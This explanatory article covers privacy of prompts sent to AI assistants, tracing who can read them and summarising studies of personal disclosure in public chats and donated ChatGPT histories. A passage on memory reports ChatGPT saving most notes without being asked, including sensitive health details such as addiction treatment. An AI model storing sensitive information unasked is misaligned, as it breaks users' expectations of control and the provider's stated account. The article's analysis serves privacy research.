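# Privacy of prompts sent to AI assistants: what people disclose and how delegation systems can protect it

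## What a prompt contains and who can read it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests written in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, summarise reports, translate messages and ask about symptoms. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT alone was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A *prompt* is everything a user sends to an assistant in one message, including pasted text and attached files. Prompts often contain private information about the sender and other people. Researchers study who can see that information and whether people could get the same help while sending less of it.

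An AI assistant composes its answers with a language model, a statistical program that has learned from a very large amount of text. Most people use a *hosted model*, which runs on servers they do not control, so their text has to leave the device to reach it. A *local model* is smaller and runs on the user's own device or on a machine the user trusts, so a prompt to it can stay there, but it is less capable. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) reports experiments that combined the two, using local models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). It describes the local side as trusted but weaker and the hosted side as untrusted but stronger. "Untrusted" here means that the user cannot check what happens to the text.

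Consider an invented nurse who asks an assistant for help with a job application:

> Write a cover letter for the ward nurse post at St Anne's Hospital, Leeds. I am Maria Keller, 41, with nine years in intensive care. I left my last post in March for cancer treatment. My referee is my brother-in-law, Tom Reed, 0113 496 0142.

### How a prompt differs from a search query

If Maria had used a search engine, she would probably have typed "nurse cover letter example". Search queries are short. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an average of 2.4 words in a month's sample of about 15 million MSN searches. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) cites an estimate that 82% of US queries have three words or fewer. Both figures predate chat assistants. Google ignores everything after the 32nd word of a query. Maria's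 request is about 45 words long, so Google would have dropped everything after roughly the word "March", including the cancer treatment and the referee.

Assistants have no such cut-off at ordinary lengths, and some people write long prompts. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot with 1,543 registered users, found prompts from 5 to 8,499 characters long, with an average of 224 and a median of 117. The shortest looked like searches ("rent", "divorce"), and the longest mostly included text from documents or whole email histories.

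People paste text into prompts because much of the help they want is with existing text. Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify roughly a million ChatGPT messages and found that writing made up about 40% of work-related use in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarize text the user had supplied. That text may well be someone else's, such as a colleague's email or a client's contract.

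People also describe their circumstances when they want advice that suits them. Chatterji and colleagues separate requests for information, which have the same answer for everybody, from requests for guidance, whose answer depends on the person. Asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times reveals little about a runner, but a training plan has to fit the runner, so they describe their goals, their fitness and perhaps an old injury. Requests for guidance made up roughly 29% of use in the study.

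A prompt can also expose people who didn't write it. Tom Reed presumably agreed to speak to a hospital on Maria's behalf, but nobody asked him whether an AI company might hold his name, his phone number and his family relationship to her. A pasted email thread similarly exposes everyone in it. The term for one person's sharing exposing others is *interdependent privacy*. *IDP-Bench* (2026) studies it by testing how language models handle information about several people at once.

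### From the device to the operator's logs

While Maria is typing, anyone who shares her computer can read her words, and so can any software with access to the page, such as a browser extension. The app may also record more than she sends. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, count text that a user deletes before sending among the things an AI agent can observe. In their demonstration, a writing assistant records the user's edits, including the deletion of a sentence about treatment costs.

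The next party that can read a prompt is the owner of the page or app, which may also run the model, as with ChatGPT, or may be a separate firm that passes prompts on. Like other commercial websites, chat sites run scripts from advertising and analytics firms, and those scripts can pick up what the page displays. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chat sites in May 2026 and found that nine sent users' exact prompts to outside trackers and 21 sent conversation titles. Sites generate these titles from the prompt, so Maria's could easily read "Nurse cover letter after cancer treatment". *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a smaller audit, found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared something with a third party, though for most of them this was a chat's address or identifier, and only three shared the conversation text. Private chat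 modes cut this sharing substantially.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a browser, protects the prompt between the device and the server. The owner of a café's wireless network can see that Maria has connected to an assistant but cannot read her request. The protection ends when a server decrypts the text, and that server may not belong to the company whose name is on the app. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in its developer documentation that it uses a service from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for others, to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses within the region.

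Some apps and many programming tools also send prompts through a reseller, or *router*, which offers models from many companies through one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router ends the user's encrypted connection, attaches the credentials of its own account with the model's operator, and opens a second encrypted connection to that operator. Between the two connections, the router holds the whole exchange in readable form, including any passwords or keys in the prompt or answer. A dishonest router could copy the text or change the answer, and the user could not tell from outside.

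Honest routers limit by policy what they do with prompts. OpenRouter, a large one, states that it stores prompts only if customers opt in or if a safety or legal exception applies. It offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts and answers to improve its product, and it samples a small number of prompts from all customers to categorise them. An app maker that sends prompts to model providers also depends on its contracts with them. According to its *AI Privacy* page, the code editor Zed keeps no prompts by default, and its agreements require model providers to keep none either, except for certain models whose providers retain data for safety. These companies are still technically able to read the prompts their policies cover.

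The operator's software combines Maria's request with the operator's standing instructions, the earlier messages in the chat and any "memories" from previous chats, and sends all of it to the model. Even a two-word follow-up therefore sends the details of the cancer treatment again. An ordinary hosted model processes readable text, so the machines that run it hold the prompt unencrypted at least while they produce the answer. These machines often belong to a company other than the operator. OpenAI's July 2026 list of outside processors for its business plans and its API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to its models) names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of computing infrastructure. It also lists TaskUs and Accenture, which help moderate content and may receive samples of text that OpenAI's systems have flagged.

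AI providers usually keep a copy of a conversation after the assistant answers. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse of its API can contain prompts and responses, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires. Consumer chats stay in the account's history until the user deletes them. According to an OpenAI help page, authorised staff and contractors may view such content to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. On the same page, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed.

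Users can do little about this last group of readers. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues went through the documentation of 30 AI products and found only six that let users refuse human review. Modes with names like "temporary" or "incognito" still kept a copy for 30 days at Claude, 72 hours at Gemini and 24 hours at Perplexity. Kochar and colleagues did not test whether the controls work as documented.

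### What counts as private

Researchers who measure exposure count *private units*, the separate pieces of private information in a prompt. Maria's request has six: her name, her age, her illness, the referee's name, the family tie and the phone number. The letter needs three facts: the ward nurse post, the hospital, and the nine years in intensive care. Her name must appear on the finished letter, but she can type it in herself. Her departure in March is a borderline case because a good letter may have to account for the gap, though it can do so without naming an illness.

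Three of the six units are *personally identifiable information* (PII), details that point to a person directly, such as a name, phone number, email address or account number. Software finds these fairly easily because many have a recognisable form. Maria's age is a *quasi-identifier*, a trait that can single someone out only in combination with others. Thousands of people in Leeds are 41, so her age alone doesn't identify her. Her occupation and town are also quasi-identifiers, which is a problem because the letter needs both.

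*K-anonymity* measures how identifying a combination of details is. Here k is the estimated number of people who match everything a prompt discloses, and the smaller it is, the easier the person is to find. Li and colleagues estimate k by multiplying a population by the estimated share of people with each trait, using "nurse", "Austin" and "pregnant" as an example. To apply this to Maria with invented figures, suppose that 800,000 people live in Leeds, one in a hundred is a nurse, and one nurse in forty is 41. That leaves 200 people. If one in twenty of those has worked in intensive care for nine years, ten remain, and a cancer treatment that began in March very probably leaves only Maria, even without her name. The arithmetic is rough because traits are seldom independent, and Li and colleagues caution that their own estimates are often too low for that reason.

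Whether a disclosure is wrong is a separate question from whether it identifies anyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it moves). Changing one parameter can change whether the flow is proper. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that the same detail may be fine to share with a close friend but risky to share with a manager. When Maria gives Tom's number to the hospital's recruiter, Maria is the sender, Tom is the subject, and the terms are that the recruiter will call him about the job. If she gives it to an AI company instead,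 the flow no longer matches what Tom agreed to.

*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) adapts the theory to prompts. The sender is the user, the recipient is the hosted model, and the transmission principle is that a detail should be sent only if the model needs it for the task. This makes the theory easy to test but also narrows it. Under this rule, Tom's consent doesn't matter, and his number could be sent if a task required it.

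The two basic ways to cut down a prompt are redaction and rewriting. *Redaction* deletes or masks private units and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Redacting all six units gives: "I am NAME, AGE, with nine years in intensive care. I left my last post in March for ILLNESS treatment. My referee is my RELATION, NAME, PHONE." This hides the cancer but still shows that the applicant stopped work for medical treatment and is offering a relative as referee. A simpler tool that looked only for PII would have left in the words "cancer" and "brother-in-law". *Rewriting* composes a new prompt that asks for the same help with less private content: "Write a cover letter for the ward nurse post at St Anne's Hospital, Leeds, for a nurse with nine years in intensive care. Leave gaps for the name and the referee." This prompt keeps all three needed facts and none of the six private units, and Maria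 fills the gaps on her own computer.

### Why sending less is hard

Maria's letter is an easy case because the task doesn't require her private details. A small change to the task can make them necessary. If she asks how to explain her absence since March to an interview panel, the cancer treatment is the most useful fact she can mention, and advice written without it will be generic. If she asks whether a relative makes a suitable referee, she has to disclose the family tie because the question is about it.

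Huang and colleagues make the same point with the example of a peanut allergy. An assistant needs to know about the allergy to suggest snacks for a hike, but not to write a script that renames files. A filter based on the type of information treats both requests the same way, so it either sends the allergy when the script doesn't need it or removes it when the snack suggestions depend on it. More context improves an assistant's help but also exposes more about the user. A local model could decide for each prompt what the hosted model needs and send only that, an arrangement known as *privacy-conscious delegation*. The local model, the weaker of the two, then has to judge what each task needs.

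## What people disclosed in a million public chats

How much a local model could leave out depends on what people put in their prompts. The companies that run assistants hold most of that text and seldom let outsiders study it, so researchers turned to chats that users had agreed to make public. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) began this line of measurement in *Trust No Bot*. They used software to count the personal details in 5,000 such chats, then looked at what the software had missed.

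### Where the chats came from

Their main source was WildChat, a corpus of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement that let the researchers collect, use and share what they wrote. Each record includes the user's country and a *hash* of the user's internet (IP) address, a code that hides the address but is the same each time that address appears, so researchers can see when two chats came from the same connection. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024.

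Anyone can read these chats. *WildVis* (2024) describes a search tool for the corpus. In July and August 2024, people at 962 IP addresses opened the tool more than 18,000 times. If Maria had typed her request into the free chatbot, a stranger could now find it by searching for "ward nurse". Researchers also built PUPA, a benchmark for privacy-conscious delegation, from WildChat messages that contain PII.

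For comparison, Mireshghallah and colleagues examined 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. These chats lean towards explanations, factual questions and code, and unlike WildChat's users, the people who shared them did not consent to research. Even so, the detector found a similar mix of PII in the two collections.

### How the study counted

The sample of 5,000 included only English chats and only one chat per hashed IP address. Mireshghallah and colleagues also removed chats whose first 20 characters matched another chat's, and chats in which the user typed fewer than 20 characters in all. In a separate sample without the limit of one chat per address, the most common task was writing stories, because a few heavy users asked for so many. With the limit, the most common task was explaining something. The results therefore describe the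 range of users better than they describe the bulk of the text.

Mireshghallah and colleagues read and labelled 300 of the chats by hand and settled on 21 task types, such as translation, code editing and personal advice. GPT-4 then labelled the full sample and could give one chat several types. For each type, the researchers checked 20 chats to which GPT-4 had given that label. On average, 89.2% of the labels were right, and the researchers dropped three types that scored below 70%. This check doesn't measure how often GPT-4 missed a label that applied.

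They searched for PII with Microsoft's commercial detector, part of its Azure cloud service, which marks more than 20 types of detail. After inspecting the output, they discarded types with many errors, such as passport numbers and national ID numbers. (One of the supposed passport numbers was real.)

The researchers kept finding private matters that the detector had missed, so they also drew up a list of 12 sensitive topics and had GPT-4 label the same chats with it. Checked in the same way, these labels were right 87% of the time on average, not counting one topic, copied emails and messages, which the researchers dropped for poor accuracy. The study therefore gives no figure for how often people pasted in someone else's messages, although the researchers saw it often.

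### What the chats contained

The detector found PII in over 70% of queries, and almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject outside the PII types, such as drug use or sexual preferences. It also found PII in tasks that sound impersonal, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Those two figures match the study's rates for people's names alone, so they aren't comparable with the 70%, which includes other types of PII. The detector marked an organisation in 46% of translation requests and 25% of code-editing requests.

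Pasted text explains much of this. Someone who wants a letter translated pastes the whole letter, including the names of its writer and anyone it mentions. Program files often begin with a note about their author, and one user pasted a file that gave a programmer's full name and work email address at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Code can also contain *access tokens*, strings that work like passwords for online services. The researchers found these by accident when they checked strings that the detector had labelled as international bank account numbers. None was a bank account number, and most were tokens for services such as the messaging app Telegram. A leaked token is arguably worse than a leaked name, since whoever holds it may be able to use the account until the owner cancels the token.

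People who wanted help with correspondence pasted private emails and text messages word for word, especially about work and money. In one, the writer reports that a named business contact has agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00 and that Amsterdam has been told. Others wanted help with applications. An associate professor listed courses they had taught a student, and the student's marks, to get a recommendation letter. A student wanted a polite email to the Indian Embassy about a delayed visa, with the names of both the applicant and the officer. The researchers altered the names before publishing these examples. As with Maria and her referee, these users were disclosing details of other people.

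The following table gives each topic's share in the study and how often the detector found a person's name in chats on that topic.

| Topic | Share | Chats with a detected name |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and education | 29.9% | 45% |
| Pasted code | 19.5% | 19% |
| Fandom (stories and talk about shows, games and books) | 14.0% | 88% |
| Hobbies and habits | 8.7% | 55% |
| Financial and corporate | 7.2% | 38% |
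| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% | 82% |
| Job, visa and other applications | 4.2% | 41% |
| Healthcare | 4.1% | 28% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% | 72% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% | 68% |
| Politics and religion | 0.7% | 86% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the shares as percentages of all the chats in the sample. They are more likely percentages of all the topic labels, because they add up to 99.9% even though GPT-4 could give a chat several topics or none. The overall figure of almost 15% can't cover the whole list of topics, because academic matters alone came up in 22% of the chats from the United States. It may count only the more intimate topics, or only chats in which the detector found nothing, but the researchers don't explain which.

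### Why a detector errs in both directions

A PII detector looks for strings that resemble names, numbers and addresses, partly by using the surrounding words, but it can't tell whether a name belongs to a real person. For example, one user asked for a screenplay in which a gang from a video game reacts to a video of Spider-Man. Requests like this are full of names that expose nobody, which is why the detector found names in 88% of fandom chats but only 28% of health chats, where a leak could do far more harm.

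The detector also misses sensitive details that don't include a name. Another user asked how much cannabis to put in a single glass of milk for a very small dose, and the detector marked nothing. In a request for an erotic story, it marked the characters' first names but not the sexual preferences, which were the part that could embarrass the user.

A filter cannot just ignore fiction either. Some users asked for a television plot with themselves as the main character, and a user can just as easily write a colleague or a former partner into a story. Mireshghallah and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tell from the text whether the details are real. If Maria asked for a short story about a nurse called Maria Keller at St Anne's Hospital, a detector would mark the same name and hospital as in her request for a cover letter.

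Detectors also make mistakes with the details they are built to find. The detector in this study marked the programming expression "object.id" as a web address and some pieces of code as organisations. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Azure's detector missed about 30% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, while Microsoft's free tool Presidio missed 3%. Seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive detail that the annotators recorded could not be detected by any of the four.

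Presidio's good result depends on the number having a standard form. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that Presidio caught only 7% of highly sensitive details and 2% of partial details, such as an incomplete number. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio reliably finds email addresses in medical and legal text but often misses locations, and that it marks medication quantities and ZIP codes as dates. Dates also made up 44.5% of the false alarms from a newer tool, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, when *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran it on 100 synthetic examples.

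Detecting personal details requires an agreed definition of what counts. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two public test sets using one written definition for each type of detail. One set had labeled the string in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. The new definition required a clue of that kind. Their own detector found 92% of the Social Security numbers in that set under the new labels and 24% under the old ones, though its output was the same. The detector's 12 categories are all structured identifiers, such as card and phone numbers, and none covers illness.

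General language models do better on sensitive details. GPT-4.1 caught 74% of the highly sensitive details in REDACT, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77%. But both are hosted models, so a user who sends them a prompt to find its private details has already disclosed those details.

### What the 70% counts

The 70% figure covers any name or organisation the detector marked, including those in a question about Microsoft's share price or a poem about Sherlock Holmes. The researchers also kept types such as dates, web addresses and quantities, but they don't state whether all of these count towards the 70%. The detector marked a person's name in 51% of chats from the United States, an organisation in 44% and a date in 32%.

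Details that directly identify someone were much rarer. In each of the 30 countries the study reports on, the detector found email addresses in at most 2% of chats and street addresses in at most 4%. When the researchers checked these rarer types by hand, almost all the labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller number when they searched instead for users who disclosed something about themselves. They took the opening messages of 40,000 conversations, half from WildChat and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. After they removed messages in other languages and sexual content, 166 messages with such disclosures remained, or about 0.4%. Some of the 166 contained no PII.

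That count understates disclosure. It leaves out later messages and details about other people, such as Tom's phone number, and the 40,000 include chats in other languages. Li and colleagues' software also made errors, scoring 72.5 out of 100 on a measure that combined missed disclosures and false alarms. The share of chats that exposed a real person probably lies between 0.4% and 70%, and neither study can narrow that range much. The 70% figure is still useful to people building filters, because it shows how often a tool that masks every name and organisation would alter a prompt, often with no benefit.

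### How far the results carry

WildChat's users weren't typical assistant users. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some chose the free service to hide from OpenAI, which might otherwise have blocked their IP addresses for prohibited requests. That would raise the share of erotic stories and attempts to get round the model's rules, and with it the share of invented names. In a random sample of 458 WildChat queries, the Washington Post classed 21% as creative writing and role-play, 18% as homework help and only 15% as work, according to Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?* Users also had to accept an agreement that let researchers publish their chats, which may have led them to disclose less. The chats can't show how many users had this in mind, or whether they thought they were writing to a tool, a company or a research team.

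WildChat's makers had also used Presidio to remove some of the PII before they released the chats, so the study measured only what was left. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Presidio often missed PII, especially when the details weren't in a standard format. It removes email addresses more dependably than any other type, so their rarity in the results is weak evidence of how often people typed them.

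The study covers only English chats, which make up 478,498 (46%) of WildChat's transcripts. The researchers excluded other languages because their tools were trained on English text, and they caution that the findings may not hold for those languages. Even among the English chats, content varied by country. Academic matters came up in half of the chats from Nigeria and 4% of those from Poland, though some countries probably supplied few chats.

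The chats are also old. They date from 2023 and 2024, when many people were trying a chatbot for the first time, and Mireshghallah and colleagues expected behaviour to change. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but it is a poor guide to that change because *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and treats findings about individual users with caution. Chat histories that people donate themselves are better evidence. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in one such collection.

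## What people disclosed in their full ChatGPT histories, and why

WildChat's users knew before they typed anything that researchers might publish it. *Data donation* avoids this problem because people download their complete past chats, which they wrote only for the assistant, and give them to researchers. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. ChatGPT also has an export function, so people elsewhere can donate their histories too.

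Studies of donated chat histories have biases too. People with embarrassing chats may refuse to take part or delete those chats first. Researchers also tend to recruit donors from websites that pay people for small online tasks, and these people may use an assistant differently from, say, office workers.

### Three hundred donated histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 *turns* (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply). Half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They received $5 for their conversations and could earn up to $7 more for a survey and other files.

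Only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity could take part, so the results describe regular users. The average donor had 461 conversations over 714 days. By contrast, nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation in the dataset, so researchers can learn little from it about how a person's use changes over time.

The researchers had GPT-4o look for personal data in each user message. They followed the GDPR's definition, which covers names and contact details as well as information about a person's finances, health, religion and political opinions. Since the donors had already given their chats to OpenAI, using an OpenAI model did not expose the text to another company.

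GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. The most common types were locations (12.9%), information about family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or project information (11.5%) and personal views and feelings (10.7%). Karnam and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of all turns, but they may be shares of only the turns that contained personal data. They add up to almost 60%, so if they were shares of all turns, each turn with personal data would have to contain nearly three of the five types on average. If they are shares of the turns with personal data, about 3% of all turns mentioned a location and about 2.6% mentioned health.

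Disclosure depended heavily on the task. Roughly half of the conversations about health and mental health contained personal data. More than half of those about job searches and drafting emails did too, as people supplied names and details of their background. Maria's request for a cover letter belongs to this group.

To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers labelled 262 turns, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o agreed with the final labels 79% of the time. If that score covers only whether a turn contained personal data, it is weak, because a labeller that never found any would score about 78%. It is stronger if GPT-4o also had to name the right type. Karnam and colleagues don't separate missed disclosures from false alarms, so their figure of 22% of turns containing personal data is a rough estimate.

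### How disclosure changed over time

Early in the period, between 60% and 70% of donors disclosed personal data. The share rose to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The types of data also became more varied, and their diversity score rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to 1.8. The researchers measured the diversity of topics with the Shannon index, which is higher when someone's messages are spread more evenly over more topics. If they used the same index in its usual form for personal data, a score of 1.2 is equivalent to an even spread over about three types, and 1.8 to about six.

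Karnam and colleagues think this may show deepening trust in ChatGPT. Heavier use could also produce much of this pattern, since someone who sends more messages is more likely to disclose something in at least one of them. The donors' topics changed too. Chats that used GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than chats that used GPT-3.5, and about half as likely to be about programming.

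Another set of donated histories gives some support to the idea that people brought more of their lives to ChatGPT without becoming more candid in each message. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* found that the first half of a person's messages contained on average 52.2% of that person's disclosures. If people had grown steadily more open, the second half would have contained more than the first. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies had different donors and labelled messages differently.

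Karnam and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the role the user gave ChatGPT in each turn. An *advisor* offers expertise, an *assistant* carries out instructions, and a *companion* chats or sympathises on an equal footing. Donors treated ChatGPT as an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. Personal data appeared in more than 35% of companion turns but in 18% to 20% of the others.

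Companionship is therefore the riskiest use per message, but companion turns are so few that they account for only about a quarter of the turns with personal data. Some of this data may be fictional, because role-play made up 43.3% of companion conversations and GPT-4o may have counted an invented character's details as the user's own.

The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, while companion turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns. Companion turns were also much more common in spoken conversations (35.2% of turns) than in other forms (13.7%). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar shift among 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or delegating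 a task, grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Individual users changed in this way too, so the growth didn't come only from new kinds of people joining.

### Health disclosures and what ChatGPT remembered

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined health disclosures in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 donors in the same four countries. They labeled each conversation with Llama 3.3, an open model they could run without sending the chats to another company. The model found health disclosures in 37,828 conversations, or 21.13%, although the paper also gives the figure as 21.31%.

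Each conversation with a disclosure received one label, for the riskiest kind of information in it.

| Kind of health disclosure | Share of the conversations with one |
|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation, given as context for a health question | about 40% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep or supplements | about 25% |
| Symptoms, pain or vital signs | 16.0% |
| The name of a hospital, clinic or doctor | 8.6% |
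| A stigmatised condition, such as addiction, HIV or a mental illness | 8.1% |
| A patient record number or other direct identifier | 1.7% |
| Living conditions that affect health | under 1% |

About two-thirds of the disclosures were of the two mildest kinds. Conversations that named a place of care, gave a direct identifier or revealed a stigmatised condition made up 3.6% of the total, or about 6,500 conversations among roughly a thousand people.

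These figures could be too high or too low because of how the chats were labelled. Zaman and Hoque instructed Llama to assume that anyone who mentions a symptom, a drug or a test result is describing their own health, unless they state otherwise. A pharmacy student who asked about a drug's side effects could therefore count as a patient. But software had already replaced many names and places in the chats with neutral placeholders, which may have hidden some hospitals and doctors. The researchers accepted 94% of the 200 labels they checked, but they applied the same rules, so the check doesn't test whether the rules were sensible.

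Brazilians disclosed health information in about 33% of conversations, compared with 18% to 19% in the other three countries. Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public healthcare lead Brazilians to ask ChatGPT instead, though they didn't test this. Women disclosed health information in 27% of their conversations and men in 18%.

The donated files also showed what ChatGPT had stored in its *memory*, a set of short notes about a user that it can draw on in later chats. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 notes about 766 donors. To see which notes users had asked for, they searched the message just before each one for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the notes without being asked.

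OpenAI's help pages told users that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. Zaman and Hoque also quote OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, so the unrequested notes did not in themselves break a promise. The study's evidence is harder to reconcile with the help pages' statement that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. The examples, which the researchers altered to protect the donors, include a note about someone's treatment for opioid addiction.

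The share of the memory that concerned health is less clear. Zaman and Hoque put it at 41%, but Llama also rated 82% of all the notes as carrying no health-privacy risk, a rating meant only for notes without personal health data. At least 1,600 notes therefore had contradictory labels. Many of these probably just recorded someone's age or job and had nothing to do with health. The researchers argue that memory keeps a disproportionate amount of high-risk information, but 3.63% of notes fell into the two highest risk levels, almost exactly the same share as in the conversations. Symptoms made up 4.3% of the disclosures in memory and 16.0% of those in the chats.

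Memory can still make a disclosure last longer than the user expects. In another altered example, ChatGPT turned a question about a cough and a fever into a note that the user had a persistent cough. If Maria mentioned her cancer treatment while asking for a cover letter, ChatGPT could save this and use it months later in a chat about something else. The study covers the version of memory in use up to February 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default in place of the list of notes, and exported files no longer appeared to include the notes.

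### Why the studies report such different rates

| Study | Rate | What it counted | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | over 70% of queries | PII, including any name or organisation | Azure's detector |
| Li and colleagues | about 0.4% of opening messages | Users' disclosures about themselves | Their own software |
| Karnam and colleagues | 22% of turns, 35% of conversations | Personal data as the GDPR defines it | GPT-4o |
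| *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* | 34.5% of messages | Twenty kinds of personal information | Llama 3.3 |
| Zaman and Hoque | 21% of conversations | Health information, including age given as context | Llama 3.3 |

The disclosure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by turn, conversation or person. A conversation counts if any of its turns contains a disclosure, and a person counts if any of their conversations does. In Karnam and colleagues' data, disclosures appeared in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations, and over 90% of people had made at least one by the end of the period.

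The last two studies in the table almost certainly had the same donors, so one can't serve as independent confirmation of the other. Both report 1,057 people, with 456 from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan, and the numbers in each age group also match. S M Mehedi Zaman is an author of both papers. The donors come from a larger group of 1,252 people, described by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, that was recruited from Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Two-thirds of that larger group were men, and many were students.

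They also used the same model, so most of the gap between their health figures must come from what they counted and how. About 1.8% of messages in the inference study received a label for physical or mental health, while 21% of conversations in Zaman and Hoque's study contained a health disclosure. One reason is that a ten-message conversation counts even if only one message is about health. Another is that the inference study had separate categories for age, jobs and lifestyle, while Zaman and Hoque counted all three as health information when they appeared in a health question.

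Instructions to the labelling model can affect the count as much as the choice of model. For the inference study, the researchers told Llama to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly indicated otherwise. This raises the count in the same way as Zaman and Hoque's rule about symptoms, whereas Li and colleagues' narrower search lowered it.

Disclosure rates also differ between countries, as the Brazilian health figures show, although part of that gap could arise if Llama labels Portuguese differently from English. No donation study has used a nationally representative sample, so the rates are useful for comparing tasks or groups within a study, but not for estimating how often people in general disclose private information to an assistant.

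### The reasons people give

Chat histories show what people disclosed but rarely why. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo observed ten computer science students at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. The students used a copy of ChatGPT's interface, connected to GPT-4o, to summarise text, sort customer complaints, search contracts and draft emails, while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. The researchers supplied documents containing invented private details and encouraged the students to treat the material as real or their own. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

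Each student did two sessions, one to four days apart. In the second, a panel opened whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth or Social Security number. It listed these details and offered to delete each one, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake, but students could ignore the panel. It didn't flag other private details, such as bank account numbers, so that the researchers could see whether students would look for these themselves.

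In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy and sent most of the sensitive details in the documents. Another cut the sender and recipient lines out of some emails but stopped doing so in later tasks. The tenth barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings. In the second session, three students removed or disguised everything that the panel flagged, five did so for some items, and two sent the flagged items unchanged. Only one student searched for details that the panel had missed, although four others noticed some or suspected that there were more.

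The most common reason, given by eight students, was relevance to the task. A student who was looking up maintenance rules in a housing contract removed the Social Security number and date of birth because neither was relevant to the rules. Another kept the names in a set of emails because a summary without them would be useless. Some students kept details if they thought removing them might make the answer even slightly worse.

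Four students decided what to share by how sensitive the information seemed. They were quick to remove Social Security numbers but disagreed about addresses, and one was surprised that a date of birth mattered. Four considered whose information it was, but they had no common rule. One was more careful with her own details than with other people's, and admitted that this was "not good". Another was happy to send his own details because they were only his. If Maria reasons like the student who was more careful with her own details, she will hesitate to mention her illness but readily send Tom's phone number.

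Three students mentioned effort. One doesn't normally remove anything from his prompts but did here because it took one click. Another avoided fake names because he would have had to change them back in the answer.

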